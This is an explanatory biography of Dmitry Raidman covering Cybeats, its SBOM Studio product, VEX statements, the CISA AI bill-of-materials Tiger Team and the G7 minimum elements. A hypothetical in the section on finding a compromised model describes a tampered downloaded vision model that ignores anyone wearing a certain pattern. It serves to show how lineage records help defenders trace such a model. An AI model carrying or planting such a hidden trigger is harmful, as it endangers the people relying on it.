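# Dmitry Raidman's career in software and AI supply-chain transparency

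## From systems engineer to founder of a device-security company

Dmitry Raidman is a software security engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Cybeats, a Toronto-area company. Cybeats sells software for managing software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable lists of a program's components and how they depend on one another. Outside the company, he is known mostly for work on extending these lists to artificial intelligence. *Dmitry Raidman*, a short biography from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), credits him with co-leading efforts on AI bills of materials with CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and with co-creating an open-source tool that generates them. It also calls him one of the original creators of SBOM formats. TechTarget's *Dmitry Raidman* makes the weaker claim that he "plays a role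 in forming" the standards. Such biographies usually come from the person or the employer, and there are few other sources on his career before 2016.

### Dependencies, SBOMs and VEX

Nearly all of Raidman's work starts from the fact that companies ship software they did not write. A security camera manufacturer, for example, writes the program that records video and sends it over the network, but gets the operating system, encryption code and image-handling code from other companies or open-source projects. These are called dependencies, meaning third-party software that a product needs to run. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a manufacturer that picked twenty libraries (packages of reusable code) may be shipping a hundred. Cybeats' *Listing Statement* (2022), the disclosure document for its stock-exchange listing, cites estimates that open-source components make up as much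 as 90% of typical software.

Suppose a researcher now finds a flaw in version 2.1 of the picture library that lets an attacker run commands on any device that opens a malformed image. The manufacturer has forty camera models on the market and needs to know which of them contain that version. If nobody kept a list, engineers have to go through the firmware, the software stored on the device, one model at a time. With an SBOM for each model, the manufacturer can search for the library and find, say, six models, including one where it came in unnoticed inside a video-streaming package.

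A camera can contain the library without being vulnerable. Perhaps four of the six models only create images and never open one from outside, so an attacker can't reach the faulty code. A hospital that owns one of those four and has its SBOM would still match the library against a public list of vulnerabilities and raise a false alarm. Suppliers deal with this by issuing a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which the hospital has to trust. In it, the supplier declares whether a particular product is affected by a known vulnerability, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

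### Jobs before Cybeats

*Dmitry Raidman*, a profile on The Org, has the fullest list of Raidman's earlier employers. Three of the jobs are undated: Bezeq International, an Israeli internet provider, where he onboarded new clients and managed existing clients' infrastructure; Allot, which makes equipment for managing network traffic; and 888holdings, an online gambling company. His title in this period was system or integration engineer, a job that involves making separately built systems work together.

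The Org gives dates for his later jobs. He was a senior DevOps engineer at the retailer Sears from 2010 to 2011 and a principal services architect at CA Technologies, a business software company, from 2011 to 2013. DevOps is the practice of running software development and operations as one largely automated process, and DevSecOps adds security checks to it. He was senior manager for DevSecOps and integration at FLIR Systems, best known for thermal cameras, from 2013 to 2015, and director of DevSecOps at SeaLights, a software-testing company, from 2015 to 2017. The Org also lists an aerospace engineering qualification from Holtz (1996 to 1999), a degree in computer engineering and management from Afeka College (2001 to 2004) and a degree in computer science from the University of Derby (2006 to 2010).

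Zonebourse's *Dmitry Raidman*, a profile on a financial site, gives the same years as The Org for FLIR and SeaLights and places the FLIR job in Canada, but this agreement is weak evidence for the dates. Both sites wrongly list him as chief technology officer of Cybeats from 2016, when he was chief executive until March 2021. The shared mistake suggests a shared origin, quite possibly a profile that Raidman wrote himself. The Org is the only source for the jobs at Sears and CA Technologies. Cybeats' 2022 filing names none of these employers and contains no biography of Raidman, only a remark that the three founders between them knew embedded software, cloud infrastructure and DevSecOps. Infosecurity Magazine's author page, *Dmitry Raidman*, describes over 20 years of work at "a number of well-known companies" without naming them.

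His own account supports the kind of work, but not the employers. Raidman (2017) wrote in *Welcome to Cybeats*, a blog post of 16 December that year, that he had overseen the building and integration of connected devices for business use, including hardware, firmware, cloud systems and mobile apps for several families of devices. Of the listed employers, FLIR fits this description best, but that is an inference.

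### Founding Cybeats

He wrote that he had seen on those projects that security "has always been neglected" when a company creates such a device. Manufacturers mostly did not know how many weaknesses their products had. Devices ran outdated operating systems and vulnerable third-party code, or lacked proper authentication or encryption, only because developers had not thought these safeguards necessary. Cameras, sensors, medical equipment and other objects with a network connection, known collectively as the "Internet of Things" (IoT), lacked protections that any office computer had.

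Firmware updates particularly bothered Raidman. A typical manufacturer would post new firmware on its website and assume that customers would notice it, know how to get it and install it promptly, but had no way of knowing whether they did. Because the server was open, an attacker could also download the firmware and reverse-engineer it to look for vulnerabilities.

Raidman started the company with Vlad Kharbash and Peter Pinsker. They incorporated it in Ontario on 20 September 2016 as FWUP Inc., apparently short for "firmware update", and renamed it Cybeats Technologies Inc. in April 2017. If the SeaLights dates are right, his jobs at the two companies overlapped. *Nearing the Start of a New Year, Cybeats Closes on $3M*, a trade report in IoT Evolution World, says the company started in Israel, which the Ontario incorporation contradicts. The confusion may come from Cybeats' description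 of its founders as former Israeli security professionals.

In October 2016, a month after the incorporation, attackers knocked out Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system, and many well-known sites went down with it. The attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices. Raidman cited the attack in his post to argue that insecure devices endangered other people as well as their owners.

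### The original product

Raidman summed up the product as "secure, protect and fix", and the three verbs correspond to stages in a device's life.

To secure a device before it left the factory, the manufacturer was to update every dependency to its latest version, so that the product shipped without known vulnerabilities. Cybeats worked with the manufacturer to keep a record of the third-party software inside. If someone later found a flaw in one of those components, Cybeats would alert the manufacturer and the customers who had installed the device. As an example, Raidman described a third-party Bluetooth driver with a flaw he called KRACK, though KRACK was a weakness in Wi-Fi encryption.

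Protection covered the gap between the discovery of a flaw and the arrival of a patch. It relied on what Cybeats called a microagent, a small program that the manufacturer built into the device's software. The most detailed description is from 2022, when Cybeats was still selling it. The agent modelled the device's normal operation, flagged departures from it, and checked whether files had changed. If it found a malicious process, such as one communicating with an internet address on Cybeats' list of hostile ones, it killed the process and could disconnect the device to stop the attack from spreading. It kept a log for investigators and regularly sent the security team a "heartbeat" with the device's status. Cybeats (2018) also described a cloud service that would analyse data from an infected device and return a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

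Most competitors monitored the network instead. That approach works with devices already in the building, but it can miss an attacker who is past the perimeter and moving from one device to the next. An agent on the device monitors what the device is doing, and since a camera does the same few things all day, odd behaviour should stand out more than it would on a laptop. Raidman claimed that the system could detect an intrusion immediately if it involved a protected device, compared with an average of 150 days to detect attackers in general, but he offered no test results. An attacker who gains full control of a device may also be able to switch off any such agent.

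To patch devices, Cybeats would send new firmware directly to them. Only authorised devices could download it, so nobody else could get a copy to study. The manufacturer would get a report of which devices had the update and would no longer have to wait for customers to visit a website.

So the product tracked third-party components from the start, as the first step toward its alerts, and this tracking later became the company's main business. Raidman's 2017 post explains "dependencies" as developers' jargon and does not use the term SBOM. By March 2021, Relay Medical (2021), which had just bought Cybeats, was telling investors that the product let development managers create, read and share component data in SBOM formats. This was still a supporting feature, less prominent in the sales pitch than the microagent.

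### Investors, and the sale to Relay Medical

On 15 January 2018, Cybeats announced its first outside investment, which The Sociable (2018) called a seed round. The venture firm iNovia Capital led it, joined by the Maple Leaf Angels group and three people from the security industry: Richard Reiner, Brian O'Higgins and Brian Bourne. Reiner became chairman. The company did not publish the amount.

In December, Cybeats (2018) announced a larger round of $3 million, led by Ripple Ventures, with money from the property-technology fund GreenSoil, the Ontario-financed MaRS IAF and the earlier backers. The company planned to concentrate on smart buildings, medical devices and critical infrastructure. The announcement doesn't specify a currency, but the figure was probably in Canadian dollars and may even have included the money raised in January. At the end of 2020, all the preferred shares Cybeats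 had ever issued, the kind that venture investors normally buy, were recorded in its accounts at C$3.09 million. Three million US dollars would have been about C$4 million at the time, and the company had almost no debt that could account for the difference.

The money led to almost no sales. Excluding government subsidies, Cybeats reported sales of C$625 in each of the last three quarters of 2020 and C$312 in the first quarter of 2021. It lost about C$801,000 in 2020 and ended the year with C$410,000 in the bank. Cybeats said its device business had only two clients. The product's design may have been part of the problem. The agent had to be installed during manufacturing, so Cybeats could not sell it to hospitals for devices they already had and instead had to persuade each device's maker to include it.

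In March 2021 the founders and investors sold the company to Relay Medical, a Toronto medical diagnostics and data science firm that later renamed itself Scryb. Relay's chief executive, Yoav Raiter, said it had already tried the technology on its own devices. The price was C$7.18 million, of which only about 7% was guaranteed in cash. Relay paid C$500,000 in cash at closing on 18 March and issued 9,311,475 shares at a deemed price of C$0.61 each, for a total of C$5.68 million. It could pay the remaining C$1 million 120 days later in cash, in shares at the same price, or both.

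The deal also included an earn-out, a further payment conditional on results, of up to C$6.72 million, mostly in shares. The former shareholders would get C$1.72 million if Cybeats reached C$1 million in gross revenue within 18 months of closing, C$3 million if it reached C$4.5 million within 30 months, and C$2 million if it passed C$9 million within 42 months. For the two later targets, the payment rose in a straight line from zero at 81% of the target to the full amount at 100%, so reaching 90% of the second target would have earned roughly C$1.4 million. These targets were high for a company with sales of a few hundred dollars a quarter. From April 2021 to June 2022 its sales came to about C$75,000, leaving less than three months to make the other C$925,000 needed for the first payment.

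In the sale announcement, wallstreet-online's *Relay Acquires IoT Cybersecurity Firm Cybeats Technologies Fortifying Critical Pandemic Device Deployments*, Raidman explained that proposed regulations in North America and Europe were pushing device manufacturers towards better security, and that Cybeats had to grow fast to serve them. He no doubt believed this, but Cybeats was also short of money. Just before the sale closed, it paid its shareholders all its remaining cash, C$113,566.

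Raidman had been chief executive since the early days, but when the deal closed he became chief technology officer of Cybeats, now a wholly owned subsidiary. Kharbash and Pinsker also stayed. Cybeats then used its new owner's money, and the infrastructure and vulnerability data left over from the device product, to build SBOM Studio, which it launched commercially in early 2022.

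## Building SBOM Studio at Cybeats

### From device agent to component lists

Cybeats kept its microagent when it started selling SBOM Studio. In May 2021, two months after buying Cybeats, Relay Medical (later renamed Scryb) presented the two products as a package (Scryb, 2021). Manufacturers would use SBOM Studio to check components while they designed and built a device, and the agent would protect the device once it was in use. Raidman called this an "umbrella solution". Two mid-sized North American firms and a multinational maker of connected devices were piloting it. That July, Cybeats announced a customer, the medical-device designer StarFish Medical, which had previously employed Scryb's chief executive, Yoav Raiter.

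In late 2021 Raidman still described SBOM Studio as an addition to the agent. He told Scryb investors that it let Cybeats cover a product from the design phase "through to its legacy", meaning the years when customers keep running old versions. A year later, when its shares began trading, Cybeats (2022) described itself as an SBOM management company and did not mention the agent. SBOM Studio was probably much easier to sell, because it needs only a file and works for any kind of software.

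It is unclear when work on SBOM Studio began. The biography in the 2022 announcement credits Raidman with inventing it in 2020, the year he also co-founded the Security Architecture Podcast. Scryb said development started only after it bought Cybeats in March 2021. Both could be true if Raidman had the idea or a prototype before the purchase. Announcements variously date the commercial launch to May 2021, September 2021 or early 2022.

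### What the rules did for demand

Cybeats based much of its sales pitch on new rules. On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that called for SBOMs from companies selling software to the federal government. Raiter said the president had "come out in support of our vision". The SBOM requirement was one of many provisions in the order, but Scryb told investors it was the primary mandate. Scryb also wrote that the Department of Homeland Security now had to issue SBOM guidelines because the House of Representatives had passed a bill on them, though a bill also needs approval from the Senate and the president to become law.

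Sales were slow to follow. In November 2022 Bob Lyle, the chief revenue officer, said demand had "grown exponentially" and cited the US order and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which was still a proposal. His evidence for the growth was the number of organisations in the sales pipeline.

Since September 2026, as Cybeats (2026) pointed out to customers, the act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. A manufacturer that needs a week to work out which products contain a component will struggle to meet that deadline. Allan Friedman, who promoted SBOMs inside the US government until 2025, also expects the act to widen demand. The summary of his RedMonk interview, *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), describes the act as "about to make this everybody's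 problem". Friedman has no evident stake in Cybeats, but he advises Spice Labs, the software supply-chain company that sponsored the interview.

### How SBOM Studio works

In slides for a talk by Raidman, Cybeats (2022) said typical software producers have hundreds or thousands of products, some of them ten years old and still in use, with tens to hundreds of releases a year. Each release can have its own SBOM. SBOM Studio is essentially a database for these files, with tools for acting on them.

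In the earlier example, a camera manufacturer has forty models and a flaw in version 2.1 of a picture library. Each time its engineers build new firmware, their tools generate an SBOM and send it to SBOM Studio. The manufacturer can also add suppliers' SBOMs, such as one for the video-streaming package that brought in the library unnoticed. The software accepts the two main standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and grades each file's quality on arrival, according to Cybeats' *SBOM System of Record*.

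The next step is to identify the component each entry refers to. An entry might give only a name and version number, perhaps with a typing error. SBOM Studio flags faulty entries, tries to correct them and adds information from other sources. It also checks each component's licence against the company's policy, since some open-source licences require a company to publish its own code.

SBOM Studio then compares the stored lists with several vulnerability data feeds, and keeps doing so after the product ships. When someone publishes the flaw in the picture library, SBOM Studio can report the six models that contain version 2.1 without rescanning any firmware.

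A large manufacturer may have thousands of such matches, so SBOM Studio re-ranks them daily using three signals. CVSS scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it in the next 30 days, and the third signal is whether anyone is known to have exploited it already. None of these depends on how a particular product uses the component, and Cybeats concedes that such scoring shows "what's dangerous in general, not what's dangerous to you". The picture library could top the list for all six cameras, including the four that never open an image from outside.

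Engineers therefore have to check each model and record the answer as a VEX decision. Cybeats now also offers an integration with AI coding agents that run inside the customer's systems. The agents check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and send back evidence and a draft VEX statement, while the source code stays with the customer.

Finally, the manufacturer shares the SBOM and the VEX statement with its customers, such as the hospital.

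### Where matching fails

All of this depends on an accurate SBOM, and the worst error an SBOM can have is a missing component. Many tools build an SBOM from the records of a package manager, the program that downloads libraries for developers. If a developer instead copied the picture library's source code into the code for a seventh camera model, those records would not include it. SBOM Studio would report only six models, and the manufacturer would leave the seventh unpatched.

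Misnamed components are more common and easier to fix. The same library can have one name in its own project, another in a Linux distribution and a third in the vulnerability database. The software misses the flaw if it requires an exact match, but loose matching flags unrelated software with a similar name. Version numbers also cause trouble because a distributor may repair a flaw without moving to the library's next version, and the repaired copy can still look vulnerable.

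Cybeats' automatic corrections should help with bad names and incomplete entries, but they can do little about unlisted components, which have no entry to correct.

The vulnerability data can also be incomplete. RedMonk's interview discusses 360,000 packages with undisclosed vulnerable code in Maven, a widely used system for distributing Java code. An SBOM could identify such a package correctly and still produce no alert, because no public record links the package to the flaw.

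### SBOM Consumer

Unlike a manufacturer, a hospital didn't write the software in its cameras, scanners and infusion pumps, can't fix it, and may own devices from a hundred companies. In early 2025, Cybeats launched a second product, SBOM Consumer, for such buyers and operators. By April, a US defence agency and the French telecoms company Orange were piloting it.

Cybeats' *SBOM Consumer* describes a process that starts with the purchase contract, in which the buyer should demand an SBOM for every release. Suppliers can upload the files through their own accounts. The main difference from SBOM Studio is that the software links each SBOM to the devices or programs the buyer has. This lets a hospital find which of its machines contain a component, while a manufacturer needs to know which product versions contain it. When a new vulnerability matches a listed component, SBOM Consumer alerts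 the hospital, which can import the supplier's VEX statement or send the supplier a query.

That leaves the buyer dependent on its suppliers. If a manufacturer sends a poor SBOM, or never answers the query, the hospital knows only that a device might be vulnerable.

### Customers and their claims

Cybeats advertises large time savings through two unnamed customers' testimonials, both dated June 2024. In one, published in *News* on the company's website, a "Lead Security Architect" wrote that the product had cut vulnerability reviews "from a day to under an hour". In the other, a "Lead Cyber Security Engineer" put the saving at about 500 hours per project on analysing and prioritising vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

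Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work for one person. That is possible for a big product with thousands of unreviewed matches, but neither customer described the projects or how they measured the time. Cybeats also exaggerated one of the quotes in the caption beside it, which reads "from days to under an hour", though the customer wrote "a day". The product page, Cybeats' *SBOM Studio*, says that "customers" "have reported" the savings, but the reports came from these two individuals.

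Cybeats (2026) made a more modest claim about a named customer, saying in its results for 2025 that SBOM Studio had reduced vulnerability-management work at Schneider Electric, the French energy-equipment company, by over 50%.

Renewals are better evidence than testimonials, because the customer has to pay again. Schneider extended its contract for several years in October 2025. Emerson, an American industrial automation company, doubled its use of SBOM Studio in April 2025 and expanded it again in December. Rockwell Automation, another large company in that industry, signed a three-year agreement in January 2025. These companies evidently find the product useful, though their renewals don't show how many hours it saves.

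### Listing, accounts and board

Scryb decided to turn Cybeats into a separate public company that could raise its own money. On 11 November 2022, Pima Zinc Corp. acquired Cybeats by merging a subsidiary with it, and then took the name Cybeats Technologies Corp. The Canadian Securities Exchange's *Cybeats Technologies Corp* page gives the listing date as 16 November, and the company announced the start of trading on 22 November. Raidman credited people who "worked hard and refused to give up".

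This roundabout deal later caused an accounting problem. Pima Zinc was the buyer on paper, and the 2022 accounts treated it as the acquirer. But Cybeats controlled the combined company, which made Cybeats the acquirer under accounting rules. The acquirer's financial history carries on in the accounts, while the other company's assets are recorded at their value on the day of the deal. The 2023 accounts treated the deal correctly, but the note explaining the change did not meet the standards. In February 2025 Cybeats (2025) replaced both years' accounts at the request of staff at the Ontario Securities Commission, the provincial regulator. The company said the change did not affect its operating results for either year, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it had overstated its sales.

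Those sales are growing from a low base. Revenue was C$2.89 million in 2025, up 49% from C$1.94 million in 2024, and the net loss fell from C$10.2 million to C$3.4 million. Growth slowed in the first quarter of 2026, when Cybeats (2026) reported revenue of C$764,000, 12% more than a year earlier. It lost C$2.43 million that quarter, of which C$1.57 million was the non-cash cost of stock options. On 1 June, management said annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, was on track to reach about C$5 million by the end of the month. The first quarter's revenue works out at only C$3.1 million a year, which is a wide gap even though new contracts can take time to appear in revenue.

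Cybeats has covered its losses largely by selling shares. It raised C$2 million in February 2025 and announced a C$1.4 million sale to an American investment fund that November. Between those two, it made its largest sale of the year, 32.37 million units at C$0.10 each, or C$3.24 million, according to Miller Thomson's *Cybeats announces closing of brokered private placement*. The three sales totaled more than twice the year's revenue. In January 2026 Cybeats gave Scryb 10 million shares to settle a debt of C$1.2 million, and in July it sold C$1.9 million of new shares, according to Newsfile's *Cybeats Technologies Corp* page.

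Cybeats appointed Cassie Crossley to its board in December 2025 (Cybeats, 2025). She had been vice president of supply chain security at Schneider Electric, where she led the adoption of SBOMs, and has written a book on software supply-chain security. She knows the product from the buyer's side, which is useful on the board of a company that sells to large manufacturers. Raidman said her decision to join "strongly validates" the company's technology, but she was already on Cybeats' advisory board, so her decision is weak evidence of what outsiders think of the technology.

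### The connector for AI agents

On 4 December 2026 Cybeats launched a connector that lets AI agents query SBOM Studio. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An analyst can ask an agent in plain language which products a newly published vulnerability affects. The agent gets the matching products and releases from SBOM Studio, along with any VEX decisions, and can start drafting a security advisory or a reply to a regulator.

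The connector is off by default, and Cybeats turns it on for a client's account only on request. The company presents this as a matter of governance, with clients working through AI tools they already control. The caution is justified because a manufacturer's SBOMs and VEX decisions together show which of its products have unpatched flaws, which would be very useful to an attacker. A client should decide which AI tools may read such data before any of them can.

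Raidman argues for the connector on the grounds that agents are becoming the normal way for developers and security teams to work, and that an agent "is only as useful as the context it has". A general-purpose agent may have detailed information about a vulnerability but none about what is inside a particular company's cameras. With the connector, he said, teams can find out "in seconds" whether they are affected. Citing a figure from the security company Rapid7, Cybeats added that attackers now exploit severe vulnerabilities an average of three days after publication, and that this leaves no time for days of manual investigation.

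He is right about context, but the point about digging is mostly an argument for having SBOM Studio. The connector's users already have it and could look up the same answer in its dashboard, so they gain only convenience and help with the paperwork that follows. They also inherit any gaps in the data. If an SBOM omits the picture library, an agent could wrongly tell the analyst that the camera is safe.

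## SBOM communities and the CISA group on AI

### The government's volunteer groups

Raidman has also worked on SBOMs outside Cybeats, in volunteer groups convened by US government agencies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, hosted the work first and published a list of the minimum contents of an SBOM in 2021. CISA then took over, and Allan Friedman led the effort at both agencies. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) credit the effort's progress to an open process that brought in software companies, security experts and open-source developers.

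The agencies arranged the discussions and the participants wrote the papers. *Improving Risk Management Decisions with SBOM Data* (2025), one of these papers, carries a disclaimer that CISA "did not draft and is not the author of this document". So Cybeats's statement that Raidman "co leads the AIBOM Tiger Team at CISA" means that he helped run a volunteer group, not that he worked or spoke for the agency.

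The same company biography credits him with "a key role in shaping the SBOM standard with the NTIA", and TechTarget mentions contributions to "pivotal documents", but neither names a document. Contributor lists don't show how large his role was. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), for example, lists only participants who wanted a mention. A listed name shows that someone took part but not what they wrote, and a missing name doesn't show that they were uninvolved. He may well have been active at NTIA, but the "key role" is his own company's description. His CISA work is much better documented from 2024 on, because the group he co-led kept minutes.

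### The "original creators" claim

OWASP's biography goes further and calls Raidman "one of the original creators of SBOM formats". A 2026 speaker biography from the events company CyberRisk Alliance contains the same sentence, so the two count as one source.

SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main SBOM formats. According to Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, SPDX developed within the Linux Foundation's community before it became an international standard in 2021, and OWASP introduced CycloneDX. *SBOM Management and Software Supply Chain Security at Scale*, from Raidman's company Cybeats, gives the same origins. These accounts credit organisations, so they don't rule out that Raidman contributed.

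The dates are a bigger problem for the claim. NTIA's working group on formats began meeting in July 2018 under JC Herz of the security company Ion Channel and Kate Stewart of the Linux Foundation. According to NTIA's *Software Component Transparency* (2021), its job was to get the agency's ideas adopted in "existing formats", so even a very active member would have been adapting formats that other people had created. At the time, Raidman was selling a device-security agent and, judging by his 2017 blog post, was not yet talking about SBOMs.

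He could instead have helped extend a format to AI. SPDX's AI working group started in 2021 and had 92 participants by May 2024. Raidman is not among the seven people who wrote its history, but that leaves many participants unnamed. Only biographies support the "original creators" line, which probably exaggerates his participation in discussions about what SBOMs should contain.

### The Tiger Team

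The group working on SBOMs for AI was a tiger team, a small group that takes on one specific problem. *SBOM for AI Tiger Team Advances AI Transparency* (2025), a blog post, dates its launch to May 2024. The team's minutes, *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*, begin on 24 June and list three leads: Helen Oakley of the software company SAP, Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber, and Raidman. Manifest, like Cybeats, sells software for managing SBOMs, so two of the three leads had a commercial interest in wider demand for them. Participants also came from Google, Microsoft, Red Hat, the research organisation MITRE and several US government bodies.

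At the June meeting the group agreed to cover software, models and datasets, and to leave the rest of AI security to others. It also put off arguments about terminology so that it could "get something accomplished". Possible projects included an overview paper, a list of data fields, sample files and ways to generate AIBOMs automatically. The group started with use cases, which describe who would use an AIBOM and for what.

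This order was sensible because a field is worth collecting only if someone needs it to answer a question. There is always something else a customer might like to know about a model, and SPDX's AI group had considered 103 candidate fields before settling on 36.

By mid-July the volunteers had at least eleven use cases in a spreadsheet. They set out to merge these into five to eight distinct ones, each with a clear business outcome. In August they put compliance first, followed by vulnerabilities and risk assessment. They also got stuck on models that keep changing after release, because an AIBOM describes a model at one moment. They decided to begin with models that a company can ship as a finished product.

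On 12 September the team held a workshop at SBOM-a-Rama, a meeting of the SBOM community. About 30 people attended in person and about 40 connected online, but some did both, so the total was below 70.

Raidman's name first appears in an attendance list on 5 August 2024, after the group had chosen to start with use cases. He may have attended earlier meetings, since participants added their own names and some lists contain only one or two people.

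### Finding a compromised model

The first use case in the spreadsheet was an inventory of AI models. The minutes give examples of questions it should answer, such as where a company is running a particular version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, or which models were trained on the image collection LAION-5B. A model inventory serves both risk management and incident response, which Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, who attended some of the meetings, considers the most routine uses of AIBOMs.

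Suppose the camera manufacturer from the earlier example adds a feature that recognises people. Its engineers download a free model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. They install it unchanged in three cameras and fine-tune it, or train it further on their own footage, for two others. A year later, a researcher discovers that someone tampered with the original model so that it ignores anyone wearing a certain pattern. The manufacturer has to find every camera that contains the model.

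An ordinary SBOM might list the library that runs the model but not the model. An AIBOM lists the model's name, version, supplier and hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. The manufacturer searches for the name and version, then compares hashes to confirm the match. It needs both steps because, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, developers reuse and abbreviate model names. This search finds the three cameras with the unchanged model.

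It probably misses the other two. Fine-tuning changed the file, so the hash no longer matches, and the engineers may have renamed the model. The manufacturer can find these cameras only if the AIBOM records the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. It can then search for everything descended from the compromised original. This search also fails if the manufacturer bought a fine-tuned model from a supplier that didn't disclose the lineage.

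The manufacturer must then work out whether the fine-tuned cameras still have the flaw, since the extra training may have removed it. With ordinary software, it would publish the answer as a VEX statement. CISA's VEX paper gives five standard reasons for declaring a product "not affected", such as the product never running the vulnerable code. None quite fits a model whose bad behaviour seems to have disappeared in training, though a supplier may write its own explanation. At its first meeting, the Tiger Team listed a VEX for AI as a possible decision for later.

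### Raidman's recorded tasks

In November 2024 the SBOM for AI Tiger Team listed five leads for its work on data fields, including Raidman and Bardenstein. Raidman was to schedule the first session and poll members on whether to meet weekly. He also organised calls for the use-case writers, whose first drafts were due by 6 January 2025, and agreed to email the invitations and set up an extra call around New Year. In March the three leads took on preparing a second workshop, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco. In May, Oakley was to clean up the draft until the 16th and then hand it to Bardenstein and Raidman.

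These are mostly organising jobs. The minutes list Oakley for more of the work on the paper itself. She took on restructuring the working documents, merging the use cases into one text and drafting the public feedback form. However, the minutes are a poor guide to who wrote what, and many entries record promises without confirming that the work was done. They support the claim that Raidman co-led the group, but they don't show that he was the paper's main author.

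The work on fields went slowly. In October 2024 the group noted that this work might not be the top priority, and it relaunched the project in March 2025. By July 2025 the group aimed to produce a document defining the ten most important fields.

On 18 August the members discussed what organisations would want to learn from an AIBOM. Raidman answered "model parameters, size". Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and their count gives a rough idea of how much computing power the model needs. This helps a company that has to run the model on a small device or pay for the computing, and the group had discussed such costs in July. The count does little to help the manufacturer find cameras that run fine-tuned versions of the compromised model. For that it needs to know the base model, which Jacob Friedman, another participant, asked for along with the architecture.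 Friedman, Raidman and Oakley agreed to meet to work on those two fields.

### The draft and its publication

The team sent its paper to CISA's wider SBOM community in spring 2025, planned two weeks of public comment from 21 May, and released the final draft, version 0.3, on 23 June. According to *SBOM for AI Tiger Team Advances AI Transparency*, the paper covers compliance, vulnerability management, tracking of open-source models, third-party risk, intellectual property and reproducibility. The choice of topics depended partly on who had time to write. The group repeatedly lacked volunteers for the intellectual property topic and considered dropping it before Bardenstein took it on.

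In February 2025, members discussed terminology again and voted 13 to 4 for "AI SBOM" over "SBOM for AI". The final draft still has "SBOM for AI" in its title. The minutes don't include a reason for the reversal, and record only that in May Friedman, then still at CISA, promised an email about the naming decision. The G7 governments' cybersecurity agencies were about to publish a paper that used "SBOM for AI", and CISA may have wanted the names to match.

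On 9 June, Livesay (2025) reported in *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA* that the use-case paper would go on the code-sharing site GitHub first and that CISA would publish it after a review. At a meeting on 18 August, there was still no timeline, and the team was waiting for new leadership. Members generally accepted a proposal to move the work on fields to OWASP, which now also runs the generator that Oakley and Raidman created.

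CISA apparently never added the AI paper to its library. Friedman and Leiserson linked to the copy on GitHub when they cited the paper in June 2026. The risk-management paper with the disclaimer, which also came from CISA's community groups, was released through the Open Source Security Foundation in September 2025.

People have used the draft anyway. On 29 September 2025, two members of the SPDX community showed the team how SPDX's fields corresponded to the team's use cases. SPDX had released its AI fields in April 2024, before the Tiger Team existed, so the use cases served to check those fields and can't have shaped their first version. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* also links to the use cases, but Marek Grac, a member of that project, had attended Tiger Team meetings.

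### The G7's minimum elements

On 12 May 2026 CISA and its partners published the kind of field list that the Tiger Team had been working towards (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The document lists 50 elements in seven clusters, although Friedman and Leiserson put the total at 48.

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | author of the SBOM, date of last update |
| System | 9 | components, data flow |
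| Models | 13 | name, hash, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | provenance, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | supporting software, hardware |
| Security | 4 | security controls, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | security metrics, uptime |

None of the G7 elements is mandatory, and the list is five times as long as the ten fields the Tiger Team planned. The Tiger Team's draft starts from what a user needs to find out, while the G7 text defines pieces of information and mostly leaves readers to decide how to use them.

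In the example of the compromised camera model, the G7 elements are enough to find the three cameras with the unchanged model, because they include the model's name, version, identifier and hash, and the components of each system. Lineage has no element of its own and is part of the "model description", along with the model's capabilities and known limitations. A supplier could leave the original model out of that description, or mention it in a paragraph that software can't search reliably, so the two cameras with fine-tuned models could easily go unnoticed.

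Raidman's request appears in the G7 text, which gives "the number of parameters/model size" as an example under "model properties". But these are among the most basic facts about any model, and the G7 experts could have thought of them without him. CISA staff attended Tiger Team meetings and CISA co-published the G7 guidance, so ideas could have passed between the groups, but no source shows that they did. The G7 document's short reference list does not include the Tiger Team. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, credits the Italian and German agencies with negotiating the elements.

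In the only recorded exchange, in July 2025, the Tiger Team wanted a short definition of an SBOM for AI, and Friedman pointed it to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 list.

In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson criticise the G7 text for lacking the community input that went into the original SBOM work. Friedman ran that earlier process, so he is not neutral on this point. They also object that elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in completely differently, and customers' software couldn't compare the answers. They propose a shorter starting list of 21 fields for models and datasets, on top of a full SBOM, and want suppliers to state explicitly what they don't know. The list has a separate field for model lineage but none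 for model size.

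## The AIBOM Generator and Raidman's case for AI transparency

### Why Oakley and Raidman built it

While the Tiger Team was still working on its use cases, people who already generated SBOMs for their software kept asking Raidman how to make one for AI and which fields to include. He described these requests in On Location With Sean Martin and Marco Ciappelli's *Building Trust Through AI and Software Transparency* (2025), a podcast interview at the RSAC security conference. CycloneDX and SPDX could both describe AI components by then, but Raidman knew of no tool that would fill in the fields. He and Oakley decided to write one.

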